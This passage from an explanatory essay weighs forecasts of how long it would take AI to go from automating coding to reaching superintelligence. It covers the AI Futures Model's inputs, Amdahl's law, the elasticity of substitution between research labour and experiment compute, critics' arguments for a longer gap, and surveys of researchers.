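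Nobody had a long record of AI research taste to estimate the second input from, so Lifland and his colleagues looked at how quickly AIs had moved through the human range on various other measures and assumed that taste would behave similarly. They concluded that this input accounts for most of the difference from the 2025 forecast, since they had already estimated the first input for *AI 2027* and their value for the third was fairly favourable to acceleration.

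If only improvements in taste are counted, successive doublings get faster in 38 per cent of simulations using Lifland's inputs. In 17 per cent, each doubling takes at most about 0.7 times as long as the last, which was the ratio in the *AI 2027* forecast. In the median simulation, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last.

These percentages are for a company that never gets more chips or better coders. The full simulations allow for both, so takeoff is often faster than *b* alone would suggest. They give a 38 per cent chance, the same figure by coincidence, that the step from superhuman coder to superintelligence takes no longer than the median in *AI 2027*. Fewer than half as many simulations have an equally sharp acceleration. A fast takeoff usually requires each doubling to take less time than the last, but a company that keeps adding chips can still reach superintelligence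 in a few years if its doublings lengthen slowly.

The condition also applies only to the last part of the gap, after AI has taken over all of AI research. The gap begins earlier, when AI takes over coding and humans still choose the experiments. The model's estimate of how long this earlier period lasts depends on how much automatic coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste already is when it masters coding, and how quickly its taste improves. The period would end almost at once if the AI already had near-expert taste, but could last years if its taste were poor, even if *M* later turned out to exceed *β*.

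In Lifland's simulations, superintelligence arrives within a year of the automated coder in 26 per cent of cases and within three years in 43 per cent. His overall estimates, which also account for factors outside the model, were higher, at 30 and 60 per cent. He raised the three-year figure so much because the model leaves out AI's potential to speed up chip design, chip manufacture and the wider economy. These changes take longer to have an effect than better algorithms do, so they add little to the chance of a takeoff within a year. They mostly shorten the gap in cases where software progress alone would have stalled. He also thought that a company with a vast supply of AI labour would turn to kinds of research that need more thinking and less computing power.

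Kokotajlo adjusted his own results in the same direction, but he trusted the model less on takeoff than on the arrival of automated coding. He thought disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about any particular input. For example, the model assumes that experiment compute is the main constraint, and he wanted to examine more closely the steps that must happen one after another, however many chips a company has.

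### Why the group dropped its 2025 method

The 2025 forecast already contained an *r*, but derived it from a guess about how many years humans alone would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, rather than from evidence about returns to research. It used 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another. Both are well above 1, and they make each doubling take 0.64 or 0.78 times as long as the one before. The acceleration therefore followed from the guess about human-only years, and anyone who thought that guess was too low had no separate estimate of *r* to examine.

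The older method also kept the company's chips fixed throughout takeoff. With fixed chips, software progress either accelerates to superintelligence or becomes very slow, so the 2025 results had a median gap of about a year but also a substantial chance that superintelligence would arrive after 2100. In the newer model, a company that fails to accelerate keeps buying chips, so very long gaps become less likely, along with very short ones. Lifland and his colleagues still thought the newer model gave too little probability to gaps under ten years, because it left out the extra chips that AI-run factories could produce.

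Another reason for the new model was to treat the two halves of the problem together. In 2025 the group had one model for when coding would become automatic and another for what would follow, but the same facts affect both. If AI speeds up research a lot, the superhuman coder arrives sooner and the gap after it is shorter. Of the new simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35 per cent have a lower *b* than the *AI 2027* forecast, compared with 17 per cent of all simulations. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that this link was right. He pointed out that if the coder comes late, companies will have accumulated enormous numbers of chips by then, and the first methods to work may waste so much computing power that they leave a lot of room for improvement. Takeoff could then be extremely fast.

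With median inputs, moving to the new model pushed the expected date of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. Revised inputs, slower growth in chips and staff, and the need for computing power in experiments accounted for roughly a year each.

### The forecasts through 2026

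Since then the group has changed its dates far more often than its view of the gap.

| Forecast | Date of the automated coder | What follows it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Medians of late 2029 (Kokotajlo) and 2032 (Lifland) | Lifland: 30% chance of superintelligence within a year, 60% within three |
| April 2026 | Medians of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) | Little change |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Fewer very fast takeoffs in the model |
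| November 2026 | 2027 or sooner, if the superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 as expected | 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 |

In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier. AI agents had improved at long coding tasks faster than the two had expected, and companies were paying far more for them. Their median dates for top-expert-dominating AI moved earlier by about the same amount. Kokotajlo also made small changes that sped up his predicted takeoff, but most of the update concerned when the automated coder would arrive.

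The August update by Lifland and colleagues introduced a simpler way to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. It starts from a speedup factor, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. A factor of 1 means AI gives no help, so the method extrapolates the excess over 1. Kokotajlo put the factor at 2, estimated that the excess was doubling every five months, and guessed that AI could replace the whole coding staff at a factor of about 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder in about May 2028. Two other methods, based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, gave him nearly the same date. He chose all the inputs, though he did not work out the results in advance.

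The same update made takeoff in the model somewhat slower. Previously, a simulated company could benefit from a new algorithm as soon as its AIs found it. Real companies must first train a new model with the algorithm, and the group now simulates that training. The delay matters most when acceleration is strongest, because a doubling that should take a week cannot happen that fast if training takes a month. Brendan Halstead, who joined Lifland and Kokotajlo for this forecast, set a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of his simulations to allow for other such delays. He also capped takeoff at two, five or ten years in most simulations, to allow for AI that speeds up chip production. He counted takeoff as ending at top-expert-dominating AI, the milestone before superintelligence.

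Lifland meanwhile became more optimistic about taste, after early results from a test of how well AIs judge research. He raised his estimate of how fast taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 standard deviations among human researchers per year of progress at the 2025 pace. He also raised his estimate of the best researcher's advantage over the median from 3.7 times to 4 times. If researchers' value follows a lognormal distribution, *M* should be proportional to the first number and to the logarithm of the second, so these changes would raise it by about 16 per cent. With the same *β* as in December, each doubling would then take about 7 per cent longer than the last, rather than 20 per cent longer.

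Kokotajlo's estimates were 3 and 4. With Lifland's *β*, the same rough calculation makes each doubling about 11 per cent shorter than the last. Both forecasters used the same model and the same figure for the best researcher's advantage, but a modest difference over how quickly AI acquires taste put them on opposite sides of the threshold.

From August on, the group also stated that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without a deliberate slowdown. The group had not made this clear for some of its earlier dates, so part of any difference between the earlier and later dates may come from the wording.

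### Subtracting one median from another

Subtracting the median date for coding from the median date for superintelligence usually gives the wrong length for the gap. Suppose three futures are equally likely.

| | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First future | 2028 | 2033 | 5 years |
| Second future | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| Third future | 2034 | 2039 | 5 years |

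The median date for the superhuman coder is 2030 and the median date for superintelligence is 2033. The median gap between them is five years rather than three because the two median dates come from different futures.

Something similar happened with the December model. Isshiki's (一色) *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, an article for Japanese technology readers, gave the model's representative dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, a little over three years apart. But in Lifland's simulations the median time between the two milestones was about five years, and fewer than half of the simulations reached superintelligence within three years of the automated coder.

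Subtracting the median dates would give the median gap if a later superhuman coder always meant a longer gap. The simulations would then rank in the same order by coder date and by gap, so the middle one would supply both median dates and the median gap. In the model, a later coder only tends to mean a longer gap, and if Kokotajlo's argument about accumulated chips is right, it would tend to mean a shorter one. A forecaster who wants to report the median gap therefore has to measure the gap within each simulation, as Lifland did for his one-year and three-year chances, and take the median of the results.

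For the same reason, a forecast that moves both median dates forward by a year may still change the spread of possible gaps between them. The April update, which moved the medians almost in parallel, may have done this.

### Whether the acceleration has begun

The November forecast was prompted by a surprising METR report on how fast Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was making progress. Lifland and colleagues took the report to mean that AI had already sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Less than three months before, Kokotajlo's simulations, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of such a large speedup by November at less than 4 per cent. In August he had also given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By November, every forecaster in the group thought one would probably arrive in 2027.

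They reached that date by several routes, and most of these do not assume that progress compounds.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend AI's effect on staff productivity, as employees report it | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each gain in general capability on research speed | July or December 2027 |
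| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The first method assumes that progress continues at its recent pace. It gives 2027 because that pace is already well above the historical one and the group estimates that the remaining distance is short. This date does not require *M* to exceed *β*. That condition matters afterwards, when the easy part is done and the company needs many more doublings.

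The last method allows for compounding and gives the earliest date, but it depends on the simulations that the group had thought least likely. The few that reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November had unusual inputs, such as AIs that already matched a median researcher's taste in September, and these inputs also tend to make progress fast in the following months. When the group kept only simulations that also showed a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in the typical simulation that matches the November figure alone. Lifland and his colleagues could not settle why the model had been wrong. If the fault lies in its structure rather than its inputs, selecting simulations that match one measurement won't correct it.

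Ajeya Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its report. Lifland and his colleagues obtained a similar figure from a simple model of Davidson's, again on the condition that software progress can accelerate by itself.

A single measured speed-up cannot show whether that condition holds. Two measurements give a rate of growth, and it takes at least three to tell whether successive doublings are getting shorter. Even then, a company that is still automating its research can accelerate because AI is taking over more of the tasks, and that source of acceleration ends when no tasks are left. After that, further acceleration depends entirely on whether better software makes AI a better researcher faster than ideas get harder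 to find.

Some critics doubt the trends behind the forecast. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November post on Ramez Naam's site, compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. From June to October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly than predicted by either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend. If this is representative of AI research, the first milestone is further off than the November forecast implies. The finding has less bearing on *M* and *β*, although slow progress on messy tasks would be a bad sign for research taste, which consists largely of judging messy evidence.

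The LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, tested how much the November result depends on taste by splitting taste into two skills. The first is predicting which small experiments will still work at full scale. A company can check those predictions, so it can train an AI to make them. The second is judging whether a measured gain reflects anything of real value, and here the AI gets much less feedback. If both skills improve at the AI Futures Model's rate of 3 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, top-expert-dominating AI arrives in June 2027, close to the group's own median. If the second skill improves at a rate of only 0.5, the milestone arrives in February 2029. The 0.5 is assumed, not measured, but this change alone delays the milestone by 20 months.

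## The case for a gap of many years

Some forecasters expect AI to master coding very soon but to take much longer to master the rest of AI research. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, predicted that by the end of that year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person years or decades, as long as the tasks need little original thinking and the results are easy to check. It put the chance that AI would do all of AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30 per cent, though this was almost double the author's earlier estimate.

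Many critics of *AI 2027* expect a much longer gap. Their reasons differ, but several rely on Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the overall gain from speeding up the rest.

### What faster coding leaves alone

Let *p* be the share of the research cycle that goes on coding, measured in time, and let *s* be how many times faster coding becomes. The cycle then takes 1 − *p* + *p*/*s* of its old length, so

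speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*).

If coding takes up half of the research cycle and becomes 100 times faster, the new cycle takes 0.5 + 0.005 of the old time, so research goes about twice as fast. If coding takes up 80 per cent of the cycle, the same speedup makes research go about 4.8 times as fast.

| Coding's share of the cycle | Speed-up if coding is 100 times faster | Speed-up if coding takes no time |
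|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |

Beyond a certain point, faster coding makes little difference unless coding is nearly all of the work. The share of the work that is coding matters much more, and nobody knows it well. *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* pointed out that nobody had published a full list of what goes into making a new model. Existing accounts focused on experiments and left out much of the work on data, tests and training environments.

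Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that coding about 100 times faster would make research five times as fast. By Amdahl's law alone, coding would have to take up 81 per cent of the research cycle for that to be true. The larger speed-ups they forecast for later stages leave even less room for slow work. For research to go 25 times as fast, no more than 96 minutes of a researcher's 40-hour week can stay at the old pace, even if everything else becomes instant. At 250 times the limit is under ten minutes, and at 2,000 times it is 72 seconds. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* called this "pricing to perfection", and added that in practice the law often gets in the way even when engineers want only to double a system's speed.

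A low speed-up alone does not produce a gap of many years, because the gap also depends on how long humans would take, without AI help, to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate 4 years, with 10 at the top of their interval.

| Time humans alone would need | Wait if research goes twice as fast | Wait if research goes five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
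| 4 years | 2 years | 10 months |
| 10 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| 30 years | 15 years | 6 years |

The table holds the speed-up constant until the AI researcher arrives, which is reasonable for an AI that helps only with coding. If the AI gradually learned to choose experiments as well, the wait would be shorter. Anyone expecting a wait of a decade or more therefore has to believe both that coding is a modest part of the work and that the missing skills are very hard to create.

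### Better experiments and faster ones

In their forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland answered the objection by arguing that Amdahl's law treats research as a fixed list of tasks, whereas a better researcher would do different tasks. They imagined an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but worse than people at carrying them out. If carrying them out is half the work and stays at its old pace, the law limits the company to twice as many experiments. But if better choices also let the company learn three times as much from each experiment, it makes progress up to six times as fast.

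This reply works well for an AI with superior research taste. It does little for an AI that only codes, because the definition of a superhuman coder doesn't include choosing experiments. If humans still choose them, each experiment is worth about as much as before, and the limit of two still applies. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* predicted that AI would learn to choose experiments well after it learned to carry them out. If so, the reply supports the speed-ups of 25 and above, but not a speed-up of more than two just after coding is automated.

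A coder can partly get around the limit by wasting fewer runs and testing more in each one. If these improvements doubled the value of each experiment, a company whose coding took up half of the cycle would progress four times as fast, instead of twice. That is close to Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of five, but it depends on guesses about the improvements, not on the speed of coding. One reader, who thought a software intelligence explosion likely and defended *AI 2027* in a long comment on Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, expected a superhuman coder to make research about three times as fast.

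The critic also doubted that very large speed-ups were possible even with excellent taste, because AI research involves many different activities and excelling at one doesn't always make up for being slow at another. A commenter responded by imagining a company with the same chips as OpenAI but only 300 staff, who think and type 100 times more slowly and are no better than the median American engineer in the field. This company would surely make much slower progress, the commenter argued, so better and faster researchers should speed progress up by a similar amount.

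The comparison shows that researchers matter a great deal when they are scarce, but adding many more might help much less. A farm that hires a hundred times as many workers soon runs out of land, and chips might limit AI research in the same way. The critic had a different worry, that important activities might exist besides thinking about algorithms, writing code and analysing data.

### Brakes inside the laboratory

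Nathan Lambert, who has helped to train open language models and writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued in *State of play of AI progress* (April 2025) that researchers make their important advances by poking around in data, forming hunches and betting on big training runs. Companies mostly train AI to raise a narrow score by trial and error. He thought this helps to make an existing kind of model a little better, but isn't how someone decides to build GPT-3 in the first place.

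One of Lambert's examples comes from Tülu 3, a project he worked on. The team found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also made the model better at mathematics and reasoning. Lambert called this a lucky find because no score had led the team to it. The example could also support a shorter gap, because a company with thousands of cheap AI coders could test thousands of small datasets and make such finds more often, if it had enough chips to run the tests.

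In March 2026 he set out the argument more fully in *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects. For AI to improve itself explosively, he wrote, each model must help make the next one, each improvement must lead to a bigger one, and the process must not lose efficiency. He accepted that AI was already helping to build its successors, but he expected so much friction that progress would look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve.

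Part of the friction arises because an AI agent can lower a model's error on a test set without making the model more useful to users. Lambert estimated that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the late stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially because a gain in one area can damage others. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which he thought was a very different skill from improving one number. During his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, many people already expected software to find the best designs for AI models automatically, but such software never changed his job.

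Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. Lambert wrote that a researcher gains a lot by moving from one AI agent to three or four, and that some people can make good use of 30 or 40. But few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day, and he expected AI managers to have the same problem. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for this too, but guessed that it would slow a superhuman coder by at most a fifth.

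The last obstacle Lambert describes is company politics. People decide which projects get the chips, and he doubted that they would give billions of dollars' worth to AI systems doing research on their own. The reader who defended *AI 2027* found this implausible if those systems were making fast progress. The cost of running AI at a given level of performance was already falling by a factor of 9 to 40 a year, so faster research could pay for itself. The reader conceded that companies were not putting all their chips into research, which was some evidence of limited returns. Lambert had also suggested watching how companies divide their chips. He argued that if AI research sped itself up, companies would put research ahead of serving customers, so a falling share of chips for research would support his view.

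The reader and Lambert agreed more than their conclusions suggest, since *AI 2027* also assumes that coding alone brings only a moderate speed-up and that research is messy. They differed over how long humans would need to build an AI that could handle messy research. The reader thought 3 to 10 years was much more likely than 30, because the field had gone from AlexNet, an early success in recognising images, to GPT-4 in about a decade. Much of that progress came from more computing power, as the reader acknowledged, so that pace may overstate what researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips. The reader also thought that companies could train AI to predict experimental results, or reward it for insights that improved a model.

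Between the two essays, Lambert greatly raised his expectations of what AI could soon do, but changed his view much less on whether a rapid leap would follow. In April 2025 he thought one could argue that research was slowing down. By March 2026 he expected a year or more of rapid progress, and thought AI might soon meet a common definition of general AI, a drop-in replacement for most remote workers. He still expected several years of lossy improvement without a fast takeoff.

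### Research after most other jobs

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can do the whole job of a researcher, the reverse of the order usually expected. They looked at 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists, and judged that only 6 of them, and only one of the five most important, needed nothing beyond abstract reasoning. The others called for abilities such as handling samples, using equipment, working with other people and running long projects. They then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations and found a similar pattern.

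Medical scientists are a poor guide to AI research because almost all AI research happens on computers. Their need to run long projects and work with other people is more relevant to AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that AI research takes broad abilities, but they still expected AI to take it over early, because AI companies have a strong incentive to automate their own work and plenty of data about it, and the work is mostly mental. They also noted that coding was already among the jobs most exposed to AI.

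Erdil and Barnett also argued that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work, and that companies will find this more profitable than building AI that specialises in research. American labour productivity grew by 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022, and they estimated that research and development accounted for only about 0.4 percentage points of that. The economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

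This economic argument is more about where the money will come from than about the length of the gap. Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted that most of AI's value might eventually come from uses other than research, but still expected research to produce huge gains in ability in a short time. A company could build a superintelligence while research remained a small part of the economy. The argument would support a longer gap if companies used their chips to serve paying customers instead of for research, or if better software alone could not take AI much further. Erdil and Barnett expected the second, because they thought research needs data from experiments as well as ideas.

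Proponents of a long gap found some support in the history of automation. Software libraries, and later language models, had already automated much of the programming that research requires, yet science had not sped up dramatically. Amdahl's law implies this result when automation is only partial. This history is weaker evidence about an AI that does all the research, since no past tool removed the need for human judgement.

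If Erdil and Barnett are right, most of the gap falls between automated coding and automated research, and the public will see AI's progress during that time. Large numbers of people would lose jobs to AI well before it transformed science. By the time an AI could do all of AI research, it would already be good at most other work.

*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reported that in 2025 Erdil expected AI to take at least 30 to 35 years to transform economic growth, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu dismissed an intelligence explosion as implausible, but predicted that the economy would one day double every year or two. These estimates concern arrival dates and growth rather than the length of the gap, but they show that someone can reject a rapid leap from AI research and still expect enormous change.

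### A slow technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the effects of AI to unfold over decades. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity, which factories took decades to use well because owners had to reorganise work around it. Slow adoption doesn't by itself lengthen the gap to superintelligence, since a company could have a superintelligent system in its data centre before anyone else used it.

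Their account of how AI learns to do real work is more relevant to the gap. Much of the knowledge that people use at work is unwritten, so developers have to release a product, see where it fails and improve it, as makers of self-driving cars have done. If most professions are like this, an AI that was superhuman at AI research could not quickly build one that was superhuman at everything, because it would have to wait for lessons from real use. This might slow AI research less, because a company can run its own experiments.

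Narayanan and Kapoor also questioned how far AI could surpass human ability. They predicted that AI would not forecast elections meaningfully better than trained people, because elections depend so much on chance. A few tasks like that would not prevent superintelligence as the AI Futures Project defines it, since the definition covers only 95 per cent of remote jobs. But if such tasks were common, AI could not reach the last milestone through any amount of research.

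### A different route

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong starting point. They learn mainly by predicting text, and he argues that this gives them too little understanding of the physical world and no good way to plan. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a system that would learn to predict what happens next in the world and use those predictions to choose its actions. He left Meta around the end of 2025 to found a company that develops these predictive models, known as world models, and in 2026 he still held that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence.

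In talks he has also argued that errors build up as a language model writes. If each word has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, an answer of *n* words is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 words is correct 37 per cent of the time and one of 5,000 words less than 1 per cent. But the formula assumes that the model can never recover from a mistake. AI coders run tests and repair their own work, and the rapid growth in the length of task they can complete is strong evidence against this argument. That growth is weaker evidence against the argument about world models, because software gives a coder unusually clear feedback.

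If LeCun is right, a company might build a superhuman coder out of language models and then have to find a new approach to get any further. Kokotajlo and Lifland considered a related possibility, giving a 30 per cent chance that the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher would need a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from much less data. They guessed that humans alone would then need about 5 years, with an interval of 2 to 15 years. If research went only twice as fast, 15 years of work would take seven and a half.

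They expected years rather than decades because AI had overcome similar obstacles before. In their example, game-playing AI took about a decade to go from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, which learns from far less experience, though the two systems appeared only about six years apart. They also thought that most obstacles that could keep AI from mastering research in 2027 would keep it from mastering coding too. The same applies to LeCun's argument. If language models cannot plan well enough for research, they may not manage coding projects that last for months either. Both milestones would then come later, but the gap between them would not necessarily be longer.

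### Surveys about the interval

In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers to assume that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to estimate how soon machines vastly better than humans at all professions would follow. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that this would happen within two years and a 60 per cent chance within thirty.

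So researchers typically expected a wait of more than two years, and thought it quite possible that the wait would exceed thirty. That wait starts only once AI does every task, including physical ones, better than human workers. Such an AI is far beyond a superhuman coder and already does AI research. The question therefore covers little more than the last step to superintelligence, for which the AI Futures Project allows much less time. But the survey offered only widely spaced periods, so it can't distinguish a typical expectation of five years from one of twenty.

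AI Impacts has asked researchers about the argument for an intelligence explosion more directly. It asked how likely it was that, if AI did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that slightly more than half of respondents to the 2023 survey thought the argument was at least about as likely as not to be broadly correct. Fewer than a third thought it was likely.

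That question leaves out the part of the gap that Lambert, Erdil and Barnett emphasize most. A researcher could expect automated coding in 2027 and AI doing nearly all research twenty years later, and still call the argument very likely to be correct. The outcome also differs from superintelligence, since technology could advance ten times faster without any single AI far exceeding people at almost every task.

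The forecasting site Metaculus has asked how many months will separate a "weakly general" AI from a superintelligent one. That interval starts too early to measure the gap between automated coding and superintelligence, because the weaker system has to pass tests that include a conversation, school mathematics and an old video game, none of which requires it to replace a company's programmers. A three-year forecast could therefore mean that superintelligence comes a few months after automated coding, if AI passes the tests long before it can replace the programmers, or about three years after, if it does both at about the same time.

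## How far a shortage of computing power for experiments slows automated coders

Amdahl's law assumes that faster coding doesn't speed up the rest of the research cycle. This may be too strict for experiments, which make up much of the rest, because a company with plenty of labour can get more out of each hour of computing time. Forecasters disagree about how much more it can get.

Automated coders could write a hundred variants of an experiment almost instantly, but each variant would still occupy chips for hours, days or weeks. If the chips were already busy, faster coding would only lengthen the queue, unless the coders found ways to learn more from experiments on the same chips.

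Automated coders also need chips to run on, though not many at first. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026), so that share must have started at 1 per cent or less. A superhuman coder, by definition, needs only 5 per cent of the company's computing power, so the supply of chips for experiments is the more serious constraint.

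### How well labour replaces chips

Economists describe this kind of constraint with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use *σ* per cent more computing power per researcher. Economists call the two inputs substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, because extra units of one are then of little use without more of the other.

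A standard formula turns *σ* into a prediction about research. Let *K* be experiment compute, *L* research labour and *γ* the weight of computing power in research. Research output is then

*F* = [*γ* *K*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) + (1 − *γ*) *L*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)),

or simply *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1 − *γ*) if *σ* is exactly 1.

In an example where both inputs have a weight of one half, *K* stays at 1 while *L* rises from 1 to 1,000. With an elasticity of 0.5, the inner exponent is −1 and output is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or about 2. With an elasticity of 1, output is √1,000, or about 32. With an elasticity of 2, it is (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)², or about 266.

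| Elasticity | Output with 2 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

A thousandfold increase in labour is plausible. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. But the company could not use the same chips for experiments at the same time.

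With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a research cycle that is half coding, and no amount of labour can more than double output. Every elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling, but the ceiling can be high. With the same weights, it is 16 times the initial output at an elasticity of 0.8 and 512 times at 0.9. So the gap need not be long even if labour and chips are complements. The ceiling would eventually stop research from accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, but a company might reach superintelligence first.

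Lifland's newer model limits how much coding labour alone can speed up research. He told AXRP that, as he recalled, the limit is roughly 15-fold with unlimited coding labour and today's research taste and chips. That is three times the speed-up he and Kokotajlo estimated in 2025 for a superhuman coder, which would supply a lot of labour but not an unlimited amount. They estimated that humans alone would need 4 years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher. A 15-fold speed-up would cut that to about three months, whereas it would still take two years if coding labour could at most double the pace of research.

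### Evidence from four companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate the elasticity from how OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If chips can easily substitute for researchers, the companies should have shifted heavily towards chips, so the size of the shift shows the elasticity. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

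The first version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis counts raw computing power and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that when researchers became 10 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, the companies used about 26 per cent more computing power per employee. By this estimate, abundant AI labour could make up for a shortage of chips, and an intelligence explosion driven by software alone looks possible.

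The second version instead counts the near-full-size experiments the company can run. This number is its experiment compute divided by the computing power used in its largest training runs, multiplied by a constant for how well it can extrapolate from smaller tests. This assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest runs, since a method that works on a small model may fail on a big one. The resulting elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

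The two versions produce opposite results from the same data because they differ on which input became cheaper. If the price of computing power falls to a tenth while the largest training run becomes a hundred times bigger, a full-size experiment costs ten times more. In the actual data, wages made up a falling share of the companies' research spending. Measured in raw computing power, this means the companies shifted money towards the input that had become cheaper, as we would expect if one input can replace the other. But if the measure is full-size experiments, they spent more and more on the input that had become more expensive, which we would expect if they had no substitute for it.

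Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, taking the size of training runs into account should not have changed the estimate, and it changed it completely. They list other weaknesses:

- The headcounts include sales and operations staff as well as researchers.
- Many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, because only DeepMind and OpenAI had published usable accounts, and those did not cover every year.
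- The companies scaled up their training runs throughout the period, so it is hard to separate the effect of prices from the effect of scale.
- Something else, such as researchers becoming more productive, could have raised both their pay and their use of chips.

The roughest figure is the one for experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on one news report, which put OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 at a third of its spending on training, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs 10 per cent. A wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true one stayed constant, because the error cancels out when one year is compared with another. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second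 is especially vulnerable to this error, because a fixed ratio means that every company could run the same number of full-size experiments each year, so the estimate depends entirely on changes in headcount.

The two versions still disagreed when Whitfill and Wu dropped 2024, used only DeepMind's data or started in 2020. Whitfill and Wu described the first version as pointing to substitutes in every test, but its estimate fell to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1 for substitutes, when they calculated the price of computing power differently. In the formula with equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies research output by about 16 at an elasticity of 0.89 and by several hundred at 2.58.

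In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive and cite no later estimate of the elasticity. Chan and colleagues concluded in the same month that the limited data rule out a software intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow, but that nobody yet knows whether they do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model published in October, leaves the role of experiment compute to future research.

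### Innovations that pay off only at scale

Whether experiments have to grow depends on the kind of improvement researchers are looking for. Some improvements save the same proportion of computing power in a training run of any size, so a small test is enough to find them. Others, called scale-dependent innovations, save a larger proportion in larger runs, and a small test may make them look barely useful or even harmful.

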